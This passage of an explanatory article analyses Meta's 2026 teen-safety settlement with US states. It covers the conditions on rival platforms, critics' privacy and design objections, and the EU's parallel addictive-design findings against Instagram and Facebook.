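The states receive the last $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all become subject to similar limits, whether by settlement, by law or voluntarily with an outside audit. The payment also requires that any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion owe the states a comparable sum. In its public appeal, Meta names TikTok and YouTube but not Snap.

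If all three are bound, Meta's own daily limit also tightens to one hour per app, its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both last the full ten years instead of five. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the framework "will only work if all our peers join us", the Daily Journal reported.

Meta accepted the stricter limit only on condition that its rivals face one too, which is evidence that competition is one cause of the push for engagement. The condition makes sense if Meta's executives fear losing teenagers to those rivals. If performance reviews were the only reason Meta's teams pursued teenagers' time so hard, and the company itself would prefer them to stop, Meta would gain from a strict limit whatever TikTok did.

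Meta had other reasons to want this condition. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) describes it as a recruitment device that saves Meta from bearing the costs alone. Meta's willingness to pay more if rivals join may mean little, because the extra $502 million a year is less than its average daily advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when it earned $59.36 billion from ads.

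What rivals do also affects users. If a teenager who used to spend three hours a day on Instagram moves the third hour to TikTok, Meta loses an hour and the teenager may be no better off. Limits on every company would only partly solve this, because a teenager allowed an hour each on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat could still spend five hours a day on social media, plus any exempt messages and long videos. A night block on every company would be harder to evade by switching apps, since all the feeds would close at once.

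Rivals may join the settlement to avoid being sued. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, suggests that paying about $5.3 billion and changing some features could look better to Google and TikTok than years of litigation. If a state later gives a competitor easier terms, the agreement requires that state to offer Meta terms that are at least as favourable.

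### Objections to the settlement

Rossini calculates that $17 billion over ten years is only about 1% of Meta's expected revenue. The payments are larger relative to what Meta earns from teenagers, which Zuckerberg put at less than 1% of advertising revenue. At the mid-2026 rate, that would be under $2.4 billion a year, and the guaranteed instalments are about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly half. Only the settlement's product rules affect the value of another minute of use, so the payments don't change what an engineer should build. Meta owes the same amount whether teenagers spend 40 minutes a day on its apps or 100.

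Other critics think those rules miss the main causes of heavy use. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, says the agreement does not address infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as the user scrolls. Rossini lists infinite scroll among the features the settlement curbs, but the terms PPC Land describes don't restrict it. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law organisation objects to relying on parents when the default algorithms are "designed to keep kids from leaving". Her objection applies to the optional feed and the autoplay controls, but less to the daily limit, which works without parents having to do anything.

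The strongest opposition concerns privacy. To identify teenagers, Meta must estimate the age of every user in the settling states, including adults. New users who don't complete the age check within two weeks get a teenager's account, whatever age they give. In Techdirt's *Meta’s $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026), David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that estimating every user's age threatens anonymity and requires Meta to collect and keep more information about teenagers. EPIC, a privacy group, welcomed the pressure on Meta but said in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more would be needed to address "abusive underlying data practices".

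The agreement restricts how long Meta may keep data it collects solely to check ages, and it bars the company from using under-13s' data for advertising or to optimise its algorithms. These safeguards reduce the risk but do not remove it. Supporting a limit that applies only to teenagers means accepting some form of age check to identify them. Applying the limit to everybody would avoid the need for age checks, but would be far more intrusive for adults.

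Greene also worries that the states could use the rules on "age inappropriate" content to restrict information about sexuality and reproductive health. Calvert reports a broader objection that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. Meta agreed to these changes, so the settlement does not test that question. Earlier in August, in a case about a California law, a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech.

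The settlement also ended a trial that was making Meta's internal documents public. Rossini regrets that loss. It affects outsiders who want to know how Meta judges its staff, because a full trial might have revealed the goals and ratings of the teams that worked on teenagers' feeds. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, so some of that evidence may still emerge.

### Europe's cases against addictive design

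The European Union is pursuing some of what the American settlement left out. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendation systems, and concerns adults as well as minors. TikTok had received a similar preliminary finding in February, according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* (2026).

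Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the Commission's demands that Meta turn off infinite scroll and autoplay by default and make its recommendation system "less engagement-oriented", and calls their legal basis contestable. The demand about the recommendation system is closer to engineers' daily work than a time limit is, because it concerns what the ranking score is for. It is also harder to check, since Meta could add predicted survey answers to the score with a weight too low to change the feed. A regulator would need to compare the feeds themselves or ask which metrics decide whether a change launches.

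The July finding imposed no penalty, and Meta can defend itself before any final decision, as PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach addictive design* (2026) explains. Meta disagrees with the finding and says it overlooks its steps to protect teenagers, according to a news report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission issues preliminary finding* (2026). A fine could reach 6% of annual turnover, or about $12 billion on revenue of about $200 billion, which is nearly as much as Meta has guaranteed the American states over ten years.
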